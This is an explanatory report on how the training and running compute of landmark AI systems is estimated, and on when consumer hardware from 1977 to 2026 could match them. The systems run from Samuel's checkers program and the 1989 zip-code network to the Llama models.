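# The computation behind landmark AI systems, and when individuals could match it on their own hardware

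## How the computation behind an AI system is estimated

A handful of AI systems have become landmarks since the 1950s. In that decade Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and its Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was an early large language model, the kind of system that now writes text and software. These systems needed very different amounts of computation. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) puts the trend for training a learning system at about 30,000 arithmetic operations in 1952 and, for the largest systems, about 8 × 10²³ (an 8 followed by 23 zeros) in 2022, with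 growth speeding up sharply around 2010. Home computers also became faster, so individuals can now run some systems that once needed a laboratory's machine.

To work out when individuals could match the computation behind an AI system on their own hardware, we need to estimate that computation. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) argued that of the three drivers of AI progress (better methods, data and computation), computation is the easiest to measure. It also set out the two estimation methods that researchers still use.

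Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The total number of FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, sometimes called a petaflop/s-day. Reports in "GPU-days" (days of work by one graphics chip) are harder to compare, because a chip today does far more in a day than a chip ten years ago.

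Training a system and running it need separate counts. Training sets a model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training compute is the total number of operations in the final training run. Running compute, often called inference compute, is the number of operations the finished system uses to give one answer or choose one move. A developer pays for training once and for running every time somebody uses the system.

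### Counting operations from the model

A neural network's computation consists mostly of multiplications and additions. For each example that an ordinary "dense" network processes, the program multiplies every parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter, so one forward pass through a network with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP. Running a finished language model therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word).

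Training adds a pass in the other direction. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer and works back through the layers to find out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that keeps a large database of AI systems, explains why this costs twice as much as the forward pass. For each layer the program must calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, since it needs the second result to continue to the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, which makes 4N. Changing the parameters themselves adds little, because the program usually does it once for a large batch of examples. The total is 6N for each example, and for D examples or tokens:

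training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

If the program goes through the same data several times, D counts every pass.

Several of the landmark systems are exceptions to this rule. Image networks such as AlexNet reuse each parameter at many positions, so the forward pass takes two operations per connection, and there are far more connections than parameters. Some language models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for each token, so N must count only the parameters in that part. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule in this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give a figure 30 times too high.

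Long texts also increase the computation, because a language model relates each token to the earlier ones. The effect is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the simple rule with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed count 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6 per cent. The rule is much less accurate for systems that generate their own training data by playing against themselves. In AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, choosing one move in such a game took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10¹¹. An estimate that covered only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation.

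### Multiplying chips, time and speed

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised peak speed that a real job achieves. It always falls well short of 100 per cent, because chips wait for data from their own memory and from one another, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the company's technical paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports measured utilisation of 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384, and 38 per cent in a later stage with very long texts.

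Such measurements are rare. The documentation of Epoch AI's database lists a utilisation figure of this kind for only 63 of 3,731 models. The definition also varies. One version counts only the operations that contribute to the model, while another counts every operation the chips performed, including those that never affect the result. Estimators usually have to assume a value. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods section of its documentation, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs on many chips, and Erben and colleagues allow 20 to 60 per cent. Utilisation varies more on single chips, ranging from 30 to 75 per cent in Epoch AI's own tests on image networks.

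Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details to do so. Erben and colleagues prefer chip-hours for regulators, arguing that they capture every training technique automatically and reveal fewer trade secrets. Both preferences seem reasonable, since regulators can ask for the developer's logs, which outsiders like Epoch AI lack.

### One language model by both methods

Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, is a good test because Meta published nearly all the inputs. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens. Training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on NVIDIA A100s, each with a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumes the chips averaged 40 per cent of that peak.

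| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips and time | 1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

The results differ by only 9 per cent, but the method is less precise than that suggests because the 40 per cent utilisation is an assumption. At 30 per cent, the second figure would be 5.8 × 10²³, and at 50 per cent it would be 9.7 × 10²³.

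Llama 3.1 405B allows a stricter check because its utilisation was measured. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours on the H100, the A100's successor, and NVIDIA gives that chip's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second. At the measured utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, this comes to 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10 to 24 per cent above the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta budgeted for the main training run. The hours may include later stages of training and time lost to restarts, which would explain some of the excess.

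Results look similar in wider comparisons. Epoch AI found that the two methods differed by at most a factor of 1.7 in the models it checked, and Erben and colleagues report a typical factor of 1.4 across 23 models.

### Precision, memory and bandwidth

A computer can be fast enough on paper and still fail at the job.

One reason is numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed; the H100 goes from 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers to 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP in either format. But training adds up many small corrections, and low-precision numbers can round them away. For Llama 3, Meta's engineers kept some of these sums in 32 bits to make sure training converged. The fastest speed on a specification sheet may therefore be unusable for training. Manufacturers also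 quote speeds that apply only when half the parameters in each small group are zero. A "dense" speed doesn't assume this.

Memory capacity is a harder limit. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so the parameters of Llama 2 70B fill 140 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80. People who run models at home often store each parameter in 4 bits, which reduces the total to 35 gigabytes with a small loss of quality. Training needs much more room, because memory must also hold the corrections to the parameters, the running records used to calculate them, and the intermediate results of each layer. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a set of scripts for testing computing clusters, requires at least 576 chips with 80 gigabytes each for the full model. That is 46 terabytes of memory for a model whose parameters take up 0.8 terabytes. A single chip could do the same number of operations given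 enough time, but the job would not fit in its memory. Mixtures of experts need even more memory relative to their arithmetic. Trinity Large needs the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter model but the memory of a 400-billion-parameter one.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, matters most when a model writes text. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read every active parameter. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on how fast language models can generate text, therefore counts bytes read as well as operations. Suppose a card does 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, reads 10¹² bytes per second, and has room for Llama 2 70B at 16 bits. Each token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the card could do the arithmetic for about 700 tokens per second. But each token also requires reading 140 gigabytes, which limits the card to about seven tokens per second and leaves its arithmetic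 units idle 99 per cent of the time. Bandwidth limits training less, because the chip can use one reading of the parameters for many tokens at once.

### What the estimates omit, and how wrong they can be

Training compute covers the final run. Epoch AI advises against adding the trial runs researchers use to settle on a system's design, partly because developers seldom report them. Erben and colleagues also leave out failed experiments, data preparation, and the compute other models use to generate reusable training text. By contrast, the European Union's guidelines include the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press report. Two totals for the same model can therefore differ even if both are calculated correctly.

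Estimates that count only the final training run leave out the computation a laboratory used on failed experiments. A person who follows a published method doesn't have to repeat those experiments, so the final run is the right measure of the computation needed to reproduce a system, although it understates what was needed to develop it.

Epoch AI labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative", depending on the size of the range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. The estimate for Llama 2 70B is "confident". The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training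 compute from test scores, using models with known training compute as a guide. These estimates cannot be used as evidence that more computation leads to better scores, because they assume it. Reports on old systems often omit the computing set-up, and for systems from before 2012 OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Some early programs worked mainly with whole numbers, and for those Epoch AI counts integer operations instead.

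### Three tests of catching up

An individual's hardware means one computer that a private person could buy new for about 2,500 to 5,000 of today's dollars, usually with one graphics card. Such a computer can catch up with a landmark system in three ways. It matches the system in speed when it does as many operations per second as the original machine. It matches it in running when it can run a system of equal ability, whoever trained that system. And it matches it in training when its owner could train a system of equal ability within a month. The third test depends on a simple formula:

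training time = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

One H100 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or about 10²¹ FLOP in a month. Epoch AI estimates that the first transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design underlies today's language models, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, which the H100 would do in five hours. Training Llama 2 70B would take it 67 years, even if it had enough memory. The H100 is a data-centre chip, so a fairer yardstick for training at home is the NVIDIA RTX 5090, a gaming card, at its dense 16-bit speed and the same 40 per cent utilisation. Training time is proportional to the operation count, so if the true count is three times the estimate, a run estimated at one month would take three months.

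The tests can give dates that are decades apart, mainly because training a modern network takes far more computation than running it. A 500-token answer from Llama 2 70B takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training the model took as much computation as 12 billion such answers. A computer that could do the arithmetic for one answer per second would need about 380 years to train the model. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta published its parameters, so anyone with enough memory can run it without repeating the training. Programs that rely on search and hand-written rules need little or no training, so the dates for running and training them may be almost the same.

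Matching in speed can come before or after the other two. A person may have a fast enough home computer but lack the program or the data, as was long the case for systems that a company kept to itself. Methods also improve, and a newer program may need so many fewer operations to reach the same ability that a home computer equals a landmark system while still being slower than the machine that system ran on. For the same reason, the total in the training formula should come from the working recipe that needs the fewest operations at the time, and it may be much smaller than the original total.

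## What computing power an individual could buy, from 1977 to 2026

When individuals could match a landmark system depends partly on what hardware was on sale. The table lists examples from 1977 onward, one of the first years in which an individual could buy a fully assembled home computer. The first three entries are complete computers. The other four are graphics cards, and the rest of the computer costs perhaps another $1,000 to $1,500.

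| Year | Machine | Price then | Today's dollars | Peak speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Commodore PET | $795 | about 4,300 | 0.5 MIPS | 8 kilobytes | 0.001 GB per second |
| 1994 | PC with a 66 MHz 486 | about $2,000 | about 4,500 | 66 MIPS | 8 megabytes | 0.13 GB per second |
| 1997 | PC with a 233 MHz Pentium II | about $2,300 | about 4,800 | 700 MIPS | 32 megabytes | 0.5 GB per second |
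| 2010 | GTX 580 card | $499 | about 760 | 1.58 trillion FLOP per second | 1.5 GB | 192 GB per second |
| 2020 | RTX 3090 card | $1,499 | about 1,900 | 35.6 trillion FLOP per second | 24 GB | 936 GB per second |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 card | $1,599 | about 1,800 | 82.6 trillion FLOP per second | 24 GB | 1,008 GB per second |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 card | $1,999 | about 2,100 | 104.8 trillion FLOP per second | 32 GB | 1,792 GB per second |

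All the speeds are theoretical maximums. For the three computers, the maximum is the clock rate multiplied by the most instructions the processor could finish in one cycle, and real programs ran well below it. The cards' speeds are for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and those of the last three come from NVIDIA's description of the chip design behind the RTX 5090. The 1994 and 1997 prices are rough, because dozens of firms sold such machines in different configurations. The Apple II is more famous than the PET, but it cost $1,298, about $7,000 in today's money, which is beyond an ordinary budget.

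### Why MIPS and FLOP per second don't join up

Halfway down, the table switches from MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to FLOP per second. MIPS was the usual measure for general-purpose processors, while graphics cards are advertised by their FLOP per second. There is no fixed conversion between the two units, so the two halves of the table can't be combined into a single series.

The PET's processor had no instructions for floating-point arithmetic, or even for multiplying whole numbers. Multiplying two numbers with fractional parts took a small program that ran for a thousand cycles or more, so each FLOP took hundreds of instructions. The 486 had circuits for floating-point arithmetic but needed roughly 10 to 16 cycles for each addition or multiplication. It could therefore do 4 to 7 million FLOP per second, or about one FLOP in the time of a dozen simple instructions. The Pentium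 II could execute up to three instructions per cycle but start only one floating-point operation. On a modern NVIDIA card, a single instruction can do 64 FLOP, because it can make 32 arithmetic units each do a multiplication and an addition.

Instructions also differ in how much work they do. The PET worked on 8 bits at a time, so it needed 13 instructions to add two 32-bit whole numbers, which a 486 could do in one.

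The choice of unit makes a large difference over several decades. A 2008 analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, listed in Epoch AI's review of earlier studies, found that instructions per second per dollar doubled every 1.7 years and FLOP per second per dollar every 2.3 years. At those rates, over the 33 years between the PET and the GTX 580, instructions per second per dollar would grow by a factor of about 700,000 and FLOP per second per dollar by about 21,000. A comparison of home computers with an old checkers or chess machine should therefore use instructions per second or, better still, positions examined per second. FLOP is the natural unit for neural networks.

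### How graphics cards broke the trend

A general-purpose processor uses much of its circuitry to run one stream of instructions quickly, while a graphics card has many simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different pixels. The GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet, had 512 of these units running at 1.54 billion cycles per second. Each could do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, for a total of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. A good desktop processor of 2010, such as Intel's Core i7-950, peaked at about 0.1 trillion.

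That sixteenfold advantage applied only to work that splits into thousands of identical pieces. Neural networks suit this because they consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, but chess programs like those people ran on the 486 and the Pentium II don't, because they keep branching depending on earlier results. The owner also needed a way to program the card for something other than graphics. CUDA, NVIDIA's system for doing so, dates from 2007. Epoch AI leaves cards from before 2006 out of its trends because they may not be comparable with later ones.

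Moving from general-purpose processors to graphics cards gave people a one-time gain in speed per dollar of a factor of ten or more, after which progress continued at about the old pace. Epoch AI found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 per cent confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72) across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. An earlier study by the research group AI Impacts put the long-run doubling time for general-purpose processors at about 2.3 years.

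Other estimates for graphics processors are similar. Steven Ponce's chart of Epoch AI's data shows the best speed per dollar rising about a hundredfold between the GTX 280 of 2008 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX of 2022, a doubling every 2.1 years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years. The table above implies a slower doubling, every 3.1 years. In today's dollars, the GTX 580 gave about 2 billion FLOP per second per dollar and the RTX 5090 about 50 billion at its launch price. These are top-of-the-range cards, which are seldom the best value. The RTX 5090 is 66 times as fast as the GTX 580, but it cost nearly three times as much after inflation.

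Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a newer and faster rate, with performance per dollar growing 49 per cent a year since 2023, or doubling every 1.7 years. It divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. The data cover 24 data-centre chips and no gaming cards, so the rate needs care when applied to individuals. Growth was about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over the market. Much of the gain came from chips whose performance rose more than their price. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Laboratories benefit from this improvement, but a person with $5,000 can't buy a GB300.

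All of these rates use peak speeds and purchase prices. As Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes, they exclude electricity and cooling costs, and the longer trends use 32-bit speeds, which understate how fast recent cards are with the shorter number formats now common in AI.

### Memory grew more slowly

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI found that in chips used for machine learning, speed doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity about every 4 years, and memory bandwidth about every 4.1. The gap was narrower for graphics processors in general, whose memory capacity doubled every 3 years and bandwidth every 3.6.

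The cards in the table fit this pattern. Between the GTX 580 and the RTX 5090, speed doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 3.2 and memory bandwidth every 4.4. The most uneven step was from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090, when speed rose by 132 per cent and bandwidth by 8 per cent, while capacity stayed the same.

The GTX 580 could read one byte from its memory for every 8 operations, while the RTX 5090 can read one for every 58. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model can write text for one person, so a new card speeds this up far less than its advertised speed suggests.

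### The reference card

Most training now uses 16-bit numbers, so the relevant figure for training on the RTX 5090 is its dense 16-bit speed, not its 32-bit speed. NVIDIA gives this as 209.5 trillion operations per second when the card keeps its running sums in 32 bits. Keeping the sums in 16 bits doubles the speed to 419 trillion, but is risky in training. NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises "3352 AI TOPS", meaning 3,352 trillion operations per second, which is 16 times the speed with 32-bit sums. The advertised figure is a sparse 4-bit speed. The dense speed is 1,676 trillion with 4-bit numbers and 838 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

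All the home-training estimates use that last speed at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Reference card (RTX 5090) | Value |
|---|---|
| Peak speed, dense 16-bit | 2.095 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
| Useful speed at 40 per cent utilisation | 8.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second |
| Work done in a day | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Work done in 30 days | 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Work done in a year | 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Memory | 32 GB |
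| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB per second |

Training the first transformer, which took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, would take this card 23 hours. Training runs much above 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP fail the one-month test, regardless of how much memory they need. These figures assume 40 per cent utilisation, which an inexperienced owner might not reach. At 30 per cent, a 30-day job would take 40 days.

The comparison with NVIDIA's data-centre chips depends heavily on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the RTX 5090 is faster than the H200 of 2024, which Epoch AI lists at 67 trillion FLOP per second. But data-centre chips have far more circuitry for multiplying tables of 16-bit numbers. An H100 runs about 15 times faster in that format than in 32-bit, whereas the RTX 5090 only doubles its speed. An H100 is therefore equivalent to 4.7 reference cards for training.

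### Desktops with large memories

Two desktop machines launched in 2025 suit buyers who care more about memory than speed. Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip started at $3,999 with 96 GB of memory, which it reads at 819 GB per second. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, also $3,999 at launch, has 128 GB and reads it at 273 GB per second. In both machines the CPU and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, so nearly all of it is available to a model.

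A buyer who accepts lower bandwidth can get enough memory to run a larger model, such as Llama 2 70B. Even the 4-bit version of that model, at 35 GB, is slightly too big for the reference card. It fits easily on the DGX Spark, but the Spark can read the parameters only about 8 times a second, so it generates at most 8 tokens per second for one user. The Mac Studio could generate about 23.

Neither machine is a good substitute for the reference card in training. NVIDIA advertises the DGX Spark at 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, less than a third of the RTX 5090's 3,352 trillion, with both figures counted in the same generous way. These desktops mainly let individuals run a system sooner.

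### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The launch prices given so far were badly out of date by late 2026. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025, and an Epoch AI analysis covering models up to August 2025 still put its price under $2,500. On 11 September 2026, the cheapest one in Germany cost more than €5,200, against a list price of €2,099, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026).

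American prices are higher still, but trackers report different figures. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware tracker that puts the card at about $6,900, which is $4,920 above its launch price. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) reports $9,400 for October 2026, based on monitoring by the technology site TechSpot. With so few cards on sale, the figure probably depends a good deal on which shops a tracker checks and when. At either price, the card alone costs more than the whole budget for an individual's hardware.

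The cause is a shortage of memory chips. AI data centres need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make on the same production lines as ordinary memory and sell for about 30 per cent more. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 90 per cent of the world's main type of computer memory, and all three have moved production towards data centres. Micron announced in 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. Engadget cites a JP Morgan forecast that memory prices at the end of 2026 will be five times what they were in 2024.

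Supply has worsened as well as price. In TechRadar's *La disponibilidad de la RTX 5090 de Nvidia empeora día a día*, the laptop maker XMG says its orders for the laptop version of the RTX 5090 have been cut, including some that its supplier had already confirmed. NVIDIA denies that it has discontinued the card.

The prices of cheaper cards began rising later but are now rising quickly. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices rose 35 per cent in three months. TechRadar lists the RTX 5080 at $2,200, more than double its launch price and up 39 per cent in a month. Prices seem unlikely to ease soon, since Micron's chief executive expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

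This has undone several years of gains in computing power per dollar for the top card. The RTX 5090 provides about 15 billion FLOP per second per dollar at $6,900, and about 11 billion at $9,400. The RTX 3090 provided about 19 billion at its launch in 2020, in today's dollars.

An individual could therefore afford the reference card in 2025 but can't in October 2026. The best NVIDIA card that fits the budget along with the rest of a computer is the RTX 5080, which has a dense 16-bit speed of 112.6 trillion FLOP per second and 16 GB of memory, half as much as the reference card. It would do about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a month, so training at home would take 1.9 times as long as calculated for the reference card, provided the job fits in 16 GB.

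### Renting instead of buying

A person can also rent a data-centre chip by the hour, which changes what "available to individuals" means. Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory*, a bibliography, lists a 2022 offer from the cloud company CoreWeave of reserved H100s from $2.23 per hour. An individual might pay more, because rates change and reserved capacity usually requires a long commitment, but the price is good enough for a rough comparison.

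At that rate, $5,000 buys about 2,240 hours on an H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, this comes to 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 15 times what the reference card does in a month. If the rental price were twice as high, the same money would still buy more than seven times the card's monthly output. The renter can also use eight chips for an eighth of the time, which provides 640 GB of memory for jobs too large for a gaming card.

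Buying a card pays off for somebody who uses it constantly. An hour of training on the reference card is equivalent to 47 cents' worth of rented H100 time. Ignoring electricity, a card in non-stop use pays for itself after about six months if it was bought for $1,999, and after more than two years if it was bought for $9,400.

If rented hardware counted, matching a landmark system would depend only on money, since anyone with a large enough budget could have rented a laboratory's worth of chips the day the system came out. Requiring individuals to own the hardware is a stricter test, and the resulting dates reflect how powerful personal computers had become.

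## Early learning programs: checkers, zip codes and backgammon, 1959 to 1992

A home computer bought in 1997 could have trained any of three early learning programs within a month. The first, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, ran on one of IBM's largest machines of the 1950s. In 1989, a network trained for three days on a workstation to read handwritten zip codes. A few years later, a program called TD-Gammon taught itself to play backgammon nearly as well as the world's best players.

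### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel had a checkers program running on the IBM 701 in 1952. He rewrote it for the larger IBM 704 in 1954, finished a version that learned in 1955, and published his main results in 1959.

The program chose each move by looking at least three moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, and further when captures were pending. It couldn't follow every line of play to the end of the game, which Samuel estimated would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices. It scored each position it reached by adding up weighted features, such as control of the centre. It then worked backwards to find the best move, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply with the lowest score for the machine. Each move took about 30 seconds.

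Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from earlier games with the scores it had found by looking ahead. If a stored position turned up at the end of a three-move search, its score already reflected a search three moves further, so the program got the benefit of a six-move search while searching only three moves. With about 53,000 positions on magnetic tape, it became a better-than-average novice. It was good in the opening and the endgame but poor in the middle game, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to improve much there.

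The other kind, which he called generalisation, changed the weights in the scoring formula. After each move, the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the first had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour. The formula used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and the program regularly replaced the least useful one. For practice, one version, Alpha, adjusted its weights while playing another, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during the game. When Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta.

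Alpha learned quickly but erratically. In the first series of 28 games, it lost four of the first seven and played very badly. It won six of the next seven, and some fairly good amateurs then played it and found it "tricky but beatable". By the end of the series observers called it a better-than-average player, although it had just lost five of seven games to Beta. Those losses are weak evidence of decline, because Beta had inherited Alpha's earlier improvements. Samuel then changed the learning procedure to make it more stable, and in the first 28 games of a second series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He concluded that 8 to 10 hours of machine time were enough for the program to play better than he did.

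A later version of Samuel's program won a game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, an experienced player. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work left the false impression that checkers was "solved", and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. But Samuel acknowledged in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that even a much improved program couldn't outplay checkers masters. A home computer only had to play like a decent amateur to match the 1959 program.

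### The perceptron

Samuel contrasted his method with what he called the neural-net approach, in which a randomly connected network learns through reward and punishment. He thought it much more efficient to design a system for one task, even though someone then had to reprogram it for the next. One of the networks he cited was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory.

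A perceptron adds up weighted signals and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. After a wrong output, the training rule raises or lowers the weights of the signals that were active. Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron on an IBM 704 before his laboratory built the Mark I, a machine that learned to tell simple shapes and letters apart.

Epoch AI estimates that training the Mark I took 6.9 × 10⁵ operations and training a perceptron described in 1960 took 7.2 × 10⁸. The Commodore PET of 1977 could perform about a thousand floating-point operations per second, so it could have done the arithmetic for the Mark I in about 12 minutes and for the 1960 perceptron in a little over eight days. Individuals could therefore probably have matched the training of both as soon as they could buy a fully assembled computer.

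### When home computers matched the IBM 704

Samuel's paper gives a time of 408 microseconds for one routine of 16 instructions on the 704, which works out to about 39,000 instructions per second, or 0.039 MIPS. Making a move and scoring the new position with 16 features took 9 milliseconds, so the program could examine about 3,000 positions in 30 seconds. Press reports in 1958 put the price of a 704 at $2 million, more than $20 million in today's money.

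Ten hours at 39,000 instructions per second comes to 1.4 × 10⁹ instructions. Epoch AI estimates that training the checkers program took 4.3 × 10⁸ operations, about a third of that. This equals ten hours at 12,000 operations per second, roughly the 704's speed for floating-point additions. Neither figure is a very good measure of the work, because Samuel avoided multiplication where he could and relied on shifts and logical operations.

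The PET's peak of 0.5 MIPS was 13 times the 704's speed, but each instruction did less. A 704 word had 36 bits, so one word could represent all 32 playing squares of a checkerboard, and the 704 could find every piece able to move in a given direction with four instructions. The PET needed about 13 instructions for a single 32-bit addition, so the two machines were about equally fast for this kind of work. 1977 is therefore a reasonable date for matching Samuel's machine in speed.

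Memory delayed the other two tests by a few years. The complete program, including both kinds of learning, had about 6,800 instructions and needed another 3,200 words for tables and working space. At 36 bits per word, that is 45 kilobytes. The PET had 8 kilobytes, while the Commodore 64 of 1982 had 64 and a processor about as fast. It cost $595, or about $2,000 today. A skilled owner could probably have fitted a version of the program into its memory and trained it in a day or so.

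A machine with a fiftieth of the 704's speed would have passed the training test, since a month is 72 times as long as the ten hours Samuel needed. Individuals had to wait because nobody sold them a computer with enough memory.

### The 1989 zip code reader

Samuel had to supply his program with a list of features, and he knew no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. Thirty years later, in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) used backpropagation, which trains a network by a backward pass through its layers, to train one that found useful features in the pixels of handwritten digits. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, a teaching exercise for users of a research computing service, calls this possibly the first real-world application of a network trained end to end with backpropagation.

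The network had about 1,000 artificial neurons and 9,760 parameters. It learned from 7,291 greyscale images, each 16 pixels square, and went through them 23 times. Training took three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. The trained network misread 5 per cent of 2,007 digits that were not in the training set. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, reports an error rate of about 1 per cent when the system rejected the hardest 9 per cent of digits.

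As with other image networks, the operation count has to start from the connections. Reading one digit takes about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions, or 128,000 FLOP. Training takes three times as much per image:

128,000 × 3 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Epoch AI's figure is 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP, 23 times as high. Training also made 23 passes through the data, so Epoch AI may have counted the passes twice. The training time of three days supports the lower figure. At 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, the workstation would have averaged about 250,000 FLOP per second, which is believable for a machine that could do perhaps one or two million. The higher figure would require nearly 6 million per second.

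On the lower figure, a 66 MHz 486 of 1994 could have done the arithmetic in 2.5 to 4.5 hours at full speed, and probably within a day in practice. It could also have read dozens of digits per second with the finished network. Spread over a month, the training required only 25,000 FLOP per second, so some late-1980s home computers with a floating-point coprocessor could probably have managed it. Their owners would have found it harder to get thousands of labelled digits, which here came from real mail.

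### What speed, methods and data each contributed

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network with modern software and trained it on a MacBook Air laptop. The run took about 90 seconds, making it roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. He believed that the original images were lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later collection, to the same size. He also had to guess some details of the design. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original paper, but the digits were different, so this doesn't show that his version was better.

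Even after this speed-up, the program left most of the laptop's capacity unused. It averaged only 0.7 billion FLOP per second because it ran on the general-purpose processor and adjusted the parameters after every image. An A100 data-centre chip was slower than the laptop because the network was too small to keep it busy. Karpathy thought processing all the images together on a graphics chip could make training another hundred times faster.

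He then kept the network the same size and added, one after another, methods that researchers had adopted since 1989. In a separate experiment he increased the number of training images.

| Version | Training images | Passes | Test errors (of 2,007) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| + a modern measure of error (cross-entropy) | 7,291 | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
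| + a modern rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW) | 7,291 | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| + images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and simpler neurons (ReLU) | 7,291 | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with more data | 50,000 | 100 | 54 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods with more data | 50,000 | not stated | 24 | 1.25% |

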